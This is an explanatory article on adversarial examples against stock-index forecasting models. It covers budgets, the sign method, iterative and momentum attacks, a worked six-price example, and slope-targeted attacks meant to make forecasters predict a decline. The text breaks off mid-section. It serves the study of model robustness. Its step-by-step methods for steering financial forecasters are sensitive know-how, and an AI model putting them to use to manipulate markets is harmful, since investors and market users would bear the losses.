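# Adversarial examples against models that forecast stock index moves: how they are built and why they transfer

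## How index forecasters work and what an adversarial example is

A stock index forecaster is a trained model that uses past market data to predict where an index such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq will go next. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, computed amount to make the model give a different output. Researchers first described such inputs for image recognition around 2013, and several groups have built them for price forecasting models since around 2020.

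Suppose a forecaster reads the last 100 one-minute returns of an index (the percentage changes from one price to the next) and predicts a rise of 0.03% over the next half hour. Someone changes each return by 0.01 percentage points, which is half an index point when the index is at 5,000. Some returns go up and others go down, in a pattern computed from the model. The forecaster now predicts a fall of 0.07%. The 100 changes together are called the perturbation. The largest change allowed to each return, here 0.01 percentage points, is called the budget, and most papers write it as ε.

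### What goes in and what comes out

An index is a weighted average of share prices. In the Nasdaq the weights follow market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, so large companies move the index most. If one company makes up 5% of an index, a 2% fall in its shares takes 0.1% off the index. A small company's price may still be useful for prediction, according to Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Black Tuesday Attack* that fooled forecasters could bring down a market. Nobody can buy the average directly, so researchers usually test index forecasters on futures contracts or on funds that track the index. Many of the attack experiments instead use single stocks from the S&P 500, and applying their results to an index requires further argument.

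Most forecasters take prices in processed form rather than raw. The models attacked in *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) start from 25 one-minute records of a stock, each with its opening, high, low and closing price and the volume traded. A preprocessing step reduces these to 17 numbers: five recent returns, five measures of how much the price varied, five trend slopes and two further values for the last minute and the last hour. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) gave a forecaster 100 days of prices for S&P 500 stocks, along with eleven series calculated from those prices (moving averages, rolling standard deviations, returns and a rate of change). Changing a single day's price therefore alters all eleven, some of them for weeks afterwards.

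Other forecasters use an exchange's order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) condensed each snapshot of the book into one average price. Their models take 6,000 of these averages, covering one minute, and predict the price ten seconds ahead. A forecaster can also use data from several stocks at once, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) studies whether changing one stock's data can move the forecast for another. Some models also use text, such as the tweets taken in by the stock predictor in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022).

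The output may be a number, such as a future price or return. Luszczynski's model gives 20 numbers, one for each of the next 20 trading days. The output may instead be a class. Nehemya and colleagues used two classes, "increase" and "decrease". Goldblum and colleagues added a middle class for moves too small to matter, and set the thresholds so that about a third of all cases fell into it. The output may also be a probability distribution over future values, from which the user can calculate other quantities, such as the price of an option. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) describes attacks on any such quantity. A forecast of decline can therefore be a negative return, a class for falling prices, or a distribution with its average (or most of its mass) below today's price.

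### How weak the signal is

These forecasters rarely do much better than chance. Goldblum and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three stocks and measured accuracies between 34.2% and 37.1%, where guessing among three classes gives 33.3%. The standard error was up to half a percentage point, so the lowest of the nine results is hard to distinguish from guessing. They deliberately chose simple models, but they also note that profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports accuracies of 53.2% and 51.6% for a standard neural network for sequences on two sets of stock data, where guessing between two classes gives 50%.

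Nehemya and colleagues report much higher accuracy, 65.6% to 68.3%, in predicting the direction of a stock over the next five minutes. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) reports that forecasters typically explain less than 1% of the variance in daily stock returns on new data. If forecasts and outcomes follow normal distributions centred on zero with correlation ρ, they agree in sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Explaining 1% of the variance means ρ = 0.1, which gives an accuracy of 53.2%. An accuracy of 67% would require explaining about a quarter of the variance. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution and the 1% figure is for daily returns, but 67% is very high by comparison.

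*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025) reports that most models struggle to consistently exceed 55–57% accuracy when predicting an index's direction on new data. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, got higher figures for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over 800 trading days ending in March 2024, three of the four trained models scored between 58% and 71%, while always answering "up" scored 52.6%. The task is easier than it sounds because the models see the day's opening price before predicting whether the close will be above the *previous* day's close, so the input already includes the overnight move, which is part of the answer. Chen discloses this timing, but the benchmark doesn't include a baseline that predicts a rise whenever the day opens above the previous close, so it is hard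 to tell how much of the 71% is forecasting.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, November 2026) reports a stricter test. It compared five large models, pretrained on many kinds of time series, with a forecast of no change for Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, at horizons from 5 to 120 minutes. None of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat the no-change forecast, and the best had an average error 0.7% larger. The test measured the size of the error, not the share of correct directions, so its results can't be compared directly with the accuracies above. Upadhyay also says it could not have detected a very small advantage. Still, it is the most careful recent evidence on index moves, and it found no advantage for the models.

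Charts of predicted against actual prices don't show any of this, because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's, and any forecaster that repeats today's price looks accurate. In Upadhyay's validation data, every model's predicted price levels had a correlation above 0.9996 with the actual ones, and the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation.

When Upadhyay gave the models real market data with the sign of each return drawn at random, they forecast moves of about the same size as before (0.92 to 1.14 times). Upadhyay did not test adversarial inputs, but an attack needs only a forecaster whose output responds to its input, and these models respond whether or not there is anything to learn. Most predicted moves are also close to zero, so a small shift in the forecast is enough to turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

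### The terms of an attack

To work out how to change the inputs, an attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. If raising the 42nd return by 0.01 percentage points raises the forecast by 0.001, the gradient for that return is 0.1. Anyone who has a copy of the model can compute the whole list in one pass.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings, but papers use the term for two different situations. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker send inputs to the model and see its forecasts, as a paying customer could. Nehemya and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who cannot see the model's architecture and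 has to build the perturbation on another model. This second assumption is more realistic for an investment firm's private forecasters, which outsiders cannot query.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries only to make the forecast wrong or different, while a targeted attack tries to produce one chosen output, such as "decline". Zhang and colleagues write both as a single problem. Let f be the forecaster, x the input, δ the perturbation, y a reference forecast and L a measure of the distance between two forecasts. The attacker looks for the δ within budget that maximizes σ · L(f(x + δ), y). If σ = +1 and y is the original forecast, the perturbation pushes the output away from y. If σ = −1 and y is the forecast the attacker wants, it pulls the output towards y.

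An attack that only increases a forecast's error can move the forecast in either direction. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) tests two standard attacks of this kind on a network that predicts the next day's opening price of Google stock from the past 60 days. They raised the prediction for one day by 10.6% and 24.8%, and lowered it for another by 8.3% and 16%. An attacker who wanted the network to forecast a decline would have got the wrong result on the first day.

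All of these attacks change the input to a trained model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or updates used to train the model.

The idea comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change too faint to see could make a network give an image almost any label, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first presented in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, similarly used gradients to evade classifiers in security systems. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon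 after each pixel value shifts by about the smallest step the file format can record. Networks still have this weakness, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to show how general it is.

### Nobody knows the right answer

Anyone can see that the altered image still shows a panda, so the network's answer counts as a failure. Szegedy and colleagues based their argument on the premise that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows.

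When a forecaster makes its prediction, nobody can check whether "rise" or "fall" is correct, because the outcome is still in the future. Waiting half an hour reveals the outcome only for the real price series. The altered series never happened, so there is no fact about what the market would have done after it. If the attacker had changed the actual prices, other traders might have reacted, and the outcome could have been different.

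Researchers avoid the need for future prices by using the model's own forecast in place of the true value. Zhang and colleagues do this, as do Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. An attack then succeeds if it moves the forecast far from the original. This is a sensible substitute, but it measures how much the forecast changes rather than how wrong it is, and some of the changed forecasts will by luck be more accurate than the originals.

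For weak forecasters, the drop in accuracy greatly understates how many forecasts an attack changes. If a model with two classes is right 53% of the time and an attack reverses every forecast, accuracy falls only from 53% to 47%. Counting how often the model gives the attacker's chosen forecast can also exaggerate the attack's effect. If a model already predicts "fall" on half of all days, an attack that aims for "fall" appears to work half the time even when it changes nothing.

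A perturbation meant to make a model predict "increase" might do harm on inputs that the model would have labeled "increase" anyway, and an attacker cannot know in advance which inputs those are. Nehemya and colleagues therefore computed the perturbation from past data with equal numbers of rises and falls, and measured the share of inputs that the model assigned to the target class, regardless of what the price did later.

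### What counts as small

For images, a fairly natural definition of a "small" change is one that a person does not notice. Luszczynski remarks that changes to a time series are more noticeable than changes to a picture, and a firm's software may never show the data to a person anyway. Market studies have therefore had to use other measures of size, which differ between studies.

The limit on how far an attacker may change the inputs is easiest to understand as a percentage of the price. Nehemya and colleagues keep their changes to about 0.02%, which came to roughly four cents on stocks averaging $141. Liu and colleagues allow changes of up to 2% of the average value in each dataset. A change of that size may pass unnoticed in hourly traffic counts, but one of their datasets consists of daily exchange rates, and major currencies rarely move that much in a day. In the Google study the limit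 was 0.2, while the unattacked forecasts on the two days were 0.781 and 0.662 on a normalised scale. If the inputs were on a similar scale, the attacker could shift each of them by a quarter of its value or more, which makes the large swings in predicted price less surprising.

The mathematical alternative is a norm, a single number that measures the size of a list of changes. It can be the largest change (the max norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), or a count of how many values changed. Zhang and colleagues find one norm insufficient for time series, so they cap both the count and the largest change. They also scale the cap by the variance of the input so that it is comparable across series. But variance grows with the square of the values, so unless the data have been standardised first, a series quoted in cents gets a far looser cap, relative to its values, than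 the same series quoted in dollars.

It also matters whether the norm applies to returns or to prices. The price at step k is the starting price times (1 + r₂)(1 + r₃)…(1 + r_k), so changing one early return shifts every later price. In the invented example at the start, each return moved up or down by 0.01 percentage points. If all 100 had moved up, the last price would have been about 1% too high. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) avoids this problem by carrying the gradient through the conversion between returns and prices, so that the attack can change prices instead of returns.

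An attacker who has to trade to change the data measures the size of the attack in money. Goldblum and colleagues consider three quantities: cost, which is the value the attacker's holdings lose over the minute; capital required, which is the money needed to pay for every order placed; and relative size, which is the attacker's share of all the orders on the book. The three can differ enormously because few orders are filled in so short a time. The average cost was under a dollar in every case, while the orders required thousands of dollars in capital, so they set their limit on capital. For attacks on text, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* counts tweets and words.

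A budget in one of these units does not convert into another without knowledge of the particular market.

### Why every experiment needs random noise

Many forecasts lie close to the boundary between a predicted rise and a predicted fall, so almost any disturbance will flip some of them. To show that the computed pattern matters, an experimenter has to add random changes of the same size to the same inputs and compare how many forecasts flip.

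In theory, a computed perturbation should move a forecast much more than random noise of the same size. For small changes, the forecast moves by roughly the sum of each change times its gradient value. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that every term pushes the forecast the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out. If each of the 100 gradient values in the opening example is 0.1 in size, the computed perturbation moves the forecast by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 percentage points, enough to take it from +0.03% to −0.07%. Random signs move it by zero on average, with a typical deviation of √100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 percentage points, so the forecast stays positive nearly every time. When the gradient values are about equal in size, the attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 4 for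 a model with 17 inputs and 77 for one with 6,000.

In practice, random noise also changes some forecasts. Nehemya and colleagues report that random noise of 0.02% "fooled" the models on 16–18% of inputs, against 40–44% for their computed perturbation. They define this rate as the share of inputs misclassified, but the models were already wrong about a third of the time on clean data, so the figures make sense only as the share of forecasts that flipped. On that reading, random noise far too small for a trader to care about reversed about one forecast in six. The flips went in both directions, and the overall share of "increase" forecasts changed by no more than 2 points on average. Measuring only that share would therefore have missed the flips, and without the random-noise control, all of them would have been credited to the attack.

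Goldblum and colleagues gave their random orders a budget of over $2 million, far more than any of their computed attacks used, and accuracy stayed between 33% and 37.5%, about where it had been before. A random control that is larger than the attack and still has little effect is stronger evidence than one of equal size.

Computed changes do not always harm a forecaster more than noise of the same intensity. Liu and colleagues tested several forecasters based on language models, and in most cases the computed changes did more harm. Time-LLM was an exception on data from an electricity transformer. Its squared error was 0.089 on the clean data, 0.099 under the attack and 0.102 with plain noise.

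## Computing a perturbation that lowers the forecast

The simplest attack on a forecaster computes the gradient once and then moves every input value as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction lowers the forecast. Suppose the forecaster f reads n values and predicts a single return, and its gradient at the current input is g₁, …, gₙ. For small changes δ₁, …, δₙ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

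The forecast falls furthest when every change uses the full budget and pushes it down. That means δᵢ = −ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is negative, or in one formula,

δ = −ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) turns every positive number in the gradient into +1 and every negative number into −1, and leaves zeros alone. The forecast falls by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). As long as the approximation holds, no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further.

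Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this calculation as the "fast gradient sign method". Their version adds ε · sign(∇J(x, y)) to the input x, where ∇J is the gradient of the model's loss J(x, y). This raises the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer y. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output and subtracts the term instead of adding it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used this method to push images towards a chosen label, and it works the same way for a forecaster with the classes "increase" and "decline". If the output is a single number, the attacker doesn't need a loss. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe an earlier attack whose objective is the forecast multiplied by +1 or −1.

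### An example with six prices

This example uses an invented model, small enough to check by hand, that predicts an index's next return from its last five log returns. A log return is the difference between the logarithms of two successive prices, and for small moves it nearly equals the percentage change.

forecast = 0.05r₁ − 0.10r₂ + 0.10r₃ − 0.05r₄ + 0.15r₅

Suppose the last five returns were +0.3%, −0.1%, +0.2%, +0.2% and +0.1%. The forecast is 0.015 + 0.010 + 0.020 − 0.010 + 0.015 = +0.05%.

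The attacker can change the six prices behind these returns, each by up to 0.1%. If p₀ to p₅ are the logarithms of the prices, then r₁ = p₁ − p₀, r₂ = p₂ − p₁ and so on. Most prices appear in two returns, with opposite signs. For example, raising p₁ increases r₁ and reduces r₂ by the same amount, so the forecast's sensitivity to p₁ is its sensitivity to r₁ minus its sensitivity to r₂, or 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15. The same calculation for the other prices gives the second column of this table, and the sign method gives the fourth.

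| Log price | Sensitivity | Index before | Change | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | −0.05 | 5,000 | +0.1% | 5,005 |
| p₁ | +0.15 | 5,015 | −0.1% | 5,010 |
| p₂ | −0.20 | 5,010 | +0.1% | 5,015 |
| p₃ | +0.15 | 5,020 | −0.1% | 5,015 |
| p₄ | −0.20 | 5,030 | +0.1% | 5,035 |
| p₅ | +0.15 | 5,035 | −0.1% | 5,030 |

The absolute values of the sensitivities add up to 0.90, so the forecast falls by 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 percentage points, from +0.05% to −0.04%. The altered prices give returns of +0.1%, +0.1%, 0%, +0.4% and −0.1%, and the forecast calculated from these is also 0.005 − 0.010 + 0 − 0.020 − 0.015 = −0.04%. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign method is exact for a linear model.

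Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the forecast by about 0.04 points (0.1 × √0.15, where 0.15 is the sum of the squared sensitivities). Six prices allow 64 patterns of signs. Five make the forecast negative and five more bring it to exactly zero, so a random pattern makes the model forecast a decline about 8% of the time.

If the budget of 0.1 points applied to each return instead of each price, the forecast would fall by only 0.045 points (the absolute values of the weights add up to 0.45) and would stay just above zero. The price budget lowers the forecast by twice as much here because moving one price up and the next one down by 0.1 points each changes the return between them by 0.2 points.

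Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of −2%. The forecast has to fall by 2.05 points, which requires a budget of 2.05 / 0.90, or about 2.3% per price. That is 41 times the 0.056% needed to bring the forecast down to zero. The altered data would also look absurd, with the index moving by more than 4% in alternating directions at every step. A small perturbation is enough to flip the sign because the forecast starts so close to zero, as most return forecasts do. In a linear model, each further point of decline requires the same additional change in prices.

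### The zigzag

The changes in the table alternate between up and down. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the same "sawtooth-like pattern" in a series altered by the sign method and warn that it makes the attack easier to detect.

In a model that reads returns, this zigzag arises because the sensitivity to a price is the difference between the weights of two neighbouring returns. If a return has an unusually large weight, the price at its end gets a large positive sensitivity and the price at its start a large negative one. The zigzag in the example is perfect because the weights alternate in sign, but irregular weights are enough to produce much of it. If the weights were independent draws from a normal distribution, neighbouring prices would have sensitivities of opposite sign two times out of three. A model that gave all five returns the same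 positive weight would have no zigzag, because the weights would cancel at the four middle prices and only the oldest and newest prices would matter.

An attacker can make the perturbation smoother by penalising differences between neighbouring changes. *SWAP* (2023) describes one such method, the Smooth Gradient Method, which Pialla and colleagues developed for models that classify time series. In the six-price example, smoother perturbations lower the forecast much less. Raising all prices by the same percentage leaves the returns, and so the forecast, unchanged. A perturbation that falls in a straight line from +0.1% on the oldest price to −0.1% on the newest lowers every return by 0.04 points, but the forecast by only 0.006 points. The zigzag lowers the forecast 15 times as much with the same budget.

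### Getting from features to prices

The attacker accounted for the conversion of prices to log returns by adding up each price's effects on the forecast through the returns that use it. This is the chain rule, and it works for any preprocessing with a usable derivative. For a five-day moving average, each of the five prices receives one fifth of the forecast's sensitivity to that average. A given price enters five such averages as the window moves forward, so the attacker adds its shares from all five. For a rolling standard deviation s over n days, the forecast's sensitivity to s is multiplied by (Pᵢ − mean) / ((n − 1)s) to get the share for price Pᵢ. This factor is positive for prices above the window's mean and negative for those below it.

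Luszczynski computed all eleven series derived from the price, such as the moving average, inside PyTorch, a library that records each calculation and applies the chain rule automatically. The attack could then change the price alone and recompute the other series from it at every step. An attack that altered the price and the moving average separately might produce a combination that no price history could have.

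Preprocessing also affects which shapes of perturbation work. A zigzag of ±0.1% in prices becomes ±0.2 percentage points in the returns, but it cancels out in a 20-day moving average of the same prices, except for a tiny effect from price differences within the window. A slow drift barely changes the returns but passes almost unreduced into the average. How much zigzag an attack produces therefore depends on the features the forecaster uses.

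The chain rule needs a derivative at every stage. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) attacks a forecaster called Spacetime and notes that all its components are smooth, so gradients are easy to compute. Decision-tree models, which are common in finance, have no useful gradient because their output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) replaces the gradient with finite differences, changing one input by 0.0001 and dividing the resulting change in output by that amount. For an ordinary tree model, the output doesn't change unless the input crosses a threshold, so the method will often find no direction to move in.

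Some neural forecasters also make the gradient hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues, who tested large pretrained models, note that two of them, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, round their inputs into discrete steps, which limits access to the gradient. They suspect that TimeMoE also disrupts the gradient by routing each input to a few of its many subnetworks. Forecasters that produce random samples require another technique, which the next section explains.

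A model can be vulnerable even when its gradient is little help to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that uses no gradient. It makes a small change in one direction, keeps it if the forecast moves the way the attacker wants, and otherwise tries the opposite change. On TimeMoE, their gradient attack raised the error by 4% to 81%, depending on the dataset. SimBA raised it by 37% to 160% and did more damage on all eight datasets, none of which contains market prices. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can always use SimBA too, so the gradient attack's lower figures reflect a poor search rather than a robust model. On TimesFM, where the gradient works well, the same gradient attack raised the error to as much as 50 times its normal level.

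### Taking several steps

A neural network's gradient changes with its input, so a direction that lowers the forecast at first may stop lowering it before the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. It found that a path in the sign method's direction crosses significantly more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. The number of pieces crossed doesn't measure how much the gradient changes between them, and one step often works anyway, but the crossings give the attacker a reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

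Kurakin and colleagues' "basic iterative method" does this. Written for lowering a forecast, it starts at x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵏ − α · sign(∇f(xᵏ)) ),

where α is a step much smaller than ε. Clip moves any value that has gone more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, so the perturbation never exceeds the budget. Kurakin and colleagues also clipped to the range from 0 to 255, because a pixel can't take other values. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) has a more general version of that second limit, an optional correction that brings altered inputs back within the rules of the domain, in the original units. For price data, such a rule might be that a day's high can't be below its close. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* uses a different stopping point and ends the attack when a detector's reading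 passes its alarm threshold.

The step size determines whether the attack can use its whole budget. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* used 200 steps of 0.001 with a budget of 0.2, so a value could change by the full 0.2 only if every step moved it in the same direction, and clipping had no effect. Luszczynski set each step to 1.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps, so a value can still reach the limit if some steps move it the other way.

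In both studies, several steps increased forecast error more than one did. In the first, which used household electricity data, a single step raised the errors of three networks by 11% to 20%, and 200 steps raised them by 22% to 26%. In Luszczynski's tests on S&P 500 stocks, a single step raised the average error from $2.15 to $2.57, and the iterative method raised it to $3.38, an increase about three times as large.

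Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began the iterations at random points within the budget. This is the usual form of projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack. A random start helps the attack avoid getting stuck where every small step weakens it, even though a stronger perturbation exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The perturbations differed from each other about as much as random ones but fooled the image classifiers to nearly the same degree, so the starting point hardly affected how well the attack worked.

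Attacks on forecasters can need a random start for another reason. If the loss is the squared difference from the model's original forecast, the loss and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered input. An attack that steps by the sign of the gradient therefore never moves from that input. Any random displacement solves the problem.

Momentum is another common addition. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total v of past gradients and step according to its sign. For lowering a forecast, this becomes

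vᵏ⁺¹ = μ · vᵏ + ∇f(xᵏ) / ‖∇f(xᵏ)‖₁,
xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ − α · sign(vᵏ⁺¹).

The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count, and setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterative method. Dividing by ‖∇f‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Momentum keeps the attack moving in a steady direction when the gradient fluctuates from step to step. Dong and colleagues intended it mainly for attacks on models the attacker cannot see, and it may add nothing when the attacker has the model itself. Their single-step attack fooled the network it was built on for 72% of test images, and their plain iterative attack fooled it for all of them, so momentum could not raise that rate. Luszczynski measured an average error of $3.37 with momentum and $3.38 without.

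The six-price example would end at the same zigzag with any of these additions, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

### Choosing what to lower

When the model outputs one number, the objective mostly determines whether the attack pushes that number up or down and when the attack stops. The choice of objective matters more when the model outputs several forecasts, such as one for each of the next 20 days. At each iteration, the attack lowers a weighted sum of these forecasts, and the objective sets the weights. The table omits constant factors, and ŷₕ is the forecast for step h.

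| Objective | Weight on ŷₕ | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | 1 | Pushes every step down |
| Maximum squared error against a reference y | −(ŷₕ − yₕ) | Pushes each step further from y, up or down |
| Chosen path y′ | ŷₕ − y′ₕ | Pulls each step towards y′, hardest where the gap is largest |
| Lower endpoint slope | −1 at the first step, +1 at the last, otherwise 0 | Raises the first forecast and lowers the last |
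| Lower fitted slope | h minus the average step number | Raises the early forecasts and lowers the late ones |

Maximum error is the usual objective in robustness tests, but it is the least useful one for producing a decline because it can push a forecast either way. The weights in the slope objectives add up to zero, so raising the early forecasts counts as much as lowering the late ones, and a path can slope downwards and still end above today's price.

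An attacker has the most control when choosing the whole path that the forecast should follow. Zhang and colleagues compute this target path from the model's own forecast as y′ₕ = a · ŷₕ + c(h), where ŷₕ is the original forecast for step h. A negative a flips the forecast, which makes sense only for data centred on zero, such as returns. Setting a = 1 and c(h) = b · h, with b negative, tilts the path downwards by an amount that grows with each step. They found that attacks reached targets that change the forecast's overall shape, as a downward trend does, more successfully than targets that change only a few steps.

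Beyond a certain budget, the forecast stopped getting closer to the target and sometimes moved away again. This must be a fault in the search, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best available result can't get worse. The most sensitive inputs were usually the last ones before the forecast begins. Increasing the input from 128 to 512 values, with the attacker able to change half of them, raised the error under attack more than sevenfold.

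Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, aim at a chosen path with a different kind of search. They adapt an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers, which treats the perturbation as an unknown and looks for one that is both small and effective. Their version minimises

L = λ · L_freq + (1 − λ) · L_time.

L_time is the size of the perturbation plus the mean squared distance between the forecast and the target path. L_freq uses a Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and adds up the differences at each frequency between the altered and original inputs and between the forecast and the target. The idea is that forecasting models learn slow patterns better than fast ones, and that a perturbation is easy to notice if it disturbs the input's usual frequencies. After each round, the attack clips the result to the budget,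 as the iterative method does.

On PatchTST, a widely used forecasting network, Fre-CW brought forecasts closer to the target than the sign method or PGD on all six datasets. On one dataset of measurements from electrical transformers, the average distance from the target was 0.358 without an attack, 0.262 with PGD, 0.210 with the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.198 with the frequency term added, so most of the gain over PGD came from the different search method. Across the six datasets, the frequency term reduced the distance by a further 0.007 to 0.016, and an example plotted in the paper shows fewer small spikes in the altered input. When the goal was to maximize error, plain PGD did better than Fre-CW on one of the two datasets tested.

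These results are hard to apply to markets because the data cover weather and electricity but no prices, and the target is always 10% above the true future values, which a real attacker would not know. This target also makes the attack's success hard to interpret. On another transformer dataset, the unattacked forecast was 0.405 away from the truth and 0.420 away from the target. Nearly all the distance the attack had to close was the forecaster's own error, so some of its apparent success may have come from making the forecast more accurate.

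### Slope attacks on S&P 500 stocks

In November 2025, Luszczynski applied slope objectives to stock prices. The target was N-HiTS, a neural network that reads a series at several time scales and combines the forecasts from each. It took 100 days of input and forecast the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on 360 members of the S&P 500, using up to ten years of data for each, and attacked it on the first 300 days of data for 72 other members. The perturbation budget was 2% of each stock's median price.

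To measure slopes, Luszczynski moved the 100-day window through the 300 days and averaged all the forecasts made for the same day, which gave a series of 200 daily forecasts for each stock. The endpoint attack targets the slope between the first and last points of this series, and the other attack targets the slope of its line of best fit. To produce a downward trend, both attacks minimise c · e^(dm), where m is the slope and c and d are constants. This loss grows quickly as the slope rises and shrinks towards zero as the slope becomes more negative. Both attacks use the iterative sign method for their updates.

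| Attack | Average error ($) | Endpoint slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| Maximum error, one step | 2.57 | 0.0322 | 0.0234 |
| Maximum error, iterative | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Target path below the actual prices | 2.74 | 0.0332 | 0.0251 |
| Endpoint slope, downward | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Fitted slope, downward | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The slopes are in dollars per day. Without an attack, the average forecast rose by about $6.70 between the first day and the last. The endpoint attack turned this into a fall of three cents. The other attack changed a fitted rise of about $4.40 over the 200 days into a fall of $1. The attacks flattened the forecasts, but each left the slope it didn't target clearly positive.

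The attacks that caused the largest errors hardly changed the forecasts' slopes. Aiming at a path below the actual prices didn't produce a downward trend, because it lowers the whole forecast without tilting it. The endpoint attack did remove the entire upward trend, and it added only eight cents to the average error. Someone monitoring the forecaster's accuracy would probably not notice it, and a network that Luszczynski trained to detect altered price series did little better than guessing.

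Luszczynski emphasises in the abstract that the attacks can double the slope. The upward attack raised the endpoint slope from 0.0337 to 0.0676, a change of 0.0339. The downward attack lowered it by the same amount, which flattened the forecasts. The linear approximation would predict these equal and opposite changes. The doubling and the flattening look different only because the forecasts were already rising.

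The averages also hide differences between stocks. Luszczynski tried minimising c · m², which targets a slope of zero, but this reduced the average endpoint slope only to 0.0180. Luszczynski suggests that this penalty is too weak compared with the exponential one, but that can't be the full explanation, because the sign method ignores the gradient's size. While a stock's slope is positive, both objectives give the same step. They differ only once the slope is negative, when the zero-slope attack raises it and the downward attack keeps lowering it. The gap between the two averages therefore suggests that the downward attack produced falling forecasts for some stocks, which were offset by forecasts that kept rising for others. Because the slopes are in dollars, expensive stocks also count for more in the average.

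The 200-day line joins forecasts made on many different days, but a trader sees one 20-day forecast at a time, so a flat or falling line is not quite a forecast of decline as a trader would see it. Part of the flattening can come from raising the forecasts at the beginning of the period. If the window moves one day at a time, the first and last days also rest on a single forecast each, while most days in between average 20 forecasts. This may help explain why the endpoint slope moved further than the fitted one.

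Luszczynski also trained a network to generate entire altered price histories for one stock, this time to make the forecast rise. The forecast's fitted slope rose from −0.002 to 0.217. The generated daily returns looked statistically similar to real ones, except that their average fell from +0.06% to −0.10%. Over 99 days that difference compounds to a price about 14% lower, which is far outside any perturbation budget discussed so far. Most of the generated series jumped early and then dropped steeply, and the forecaster predicted a recovery.

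Larger budgets made the slope attacks stronger, but less than proportionally. Luszczynski reports the figures for the upward direction, where raising the budget from 0.5% to 4% increased the change in endpoint slope from 0.010 to 0.056. If the downward attack scales in the same way, a 4% budget would produce an average fall of about $4.40 over 200 days, which is less steep than the rise the model predicted from the unperturbed data.

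## What makes a forecast of decline confident

An attack can turn a forecast of a rise into a forecast of a fall without making it a confident one. The loss in Luszczynski's slope attacks, for instance, contains only the slope, so nothing in it raises the probability of a fall or narrows the range of outcomes. Hofweber and colleagues have a stronger result in mind, in which forecasters "predict with high confidence that the index will decline steeply". "Confidence" can mean at least four things here:

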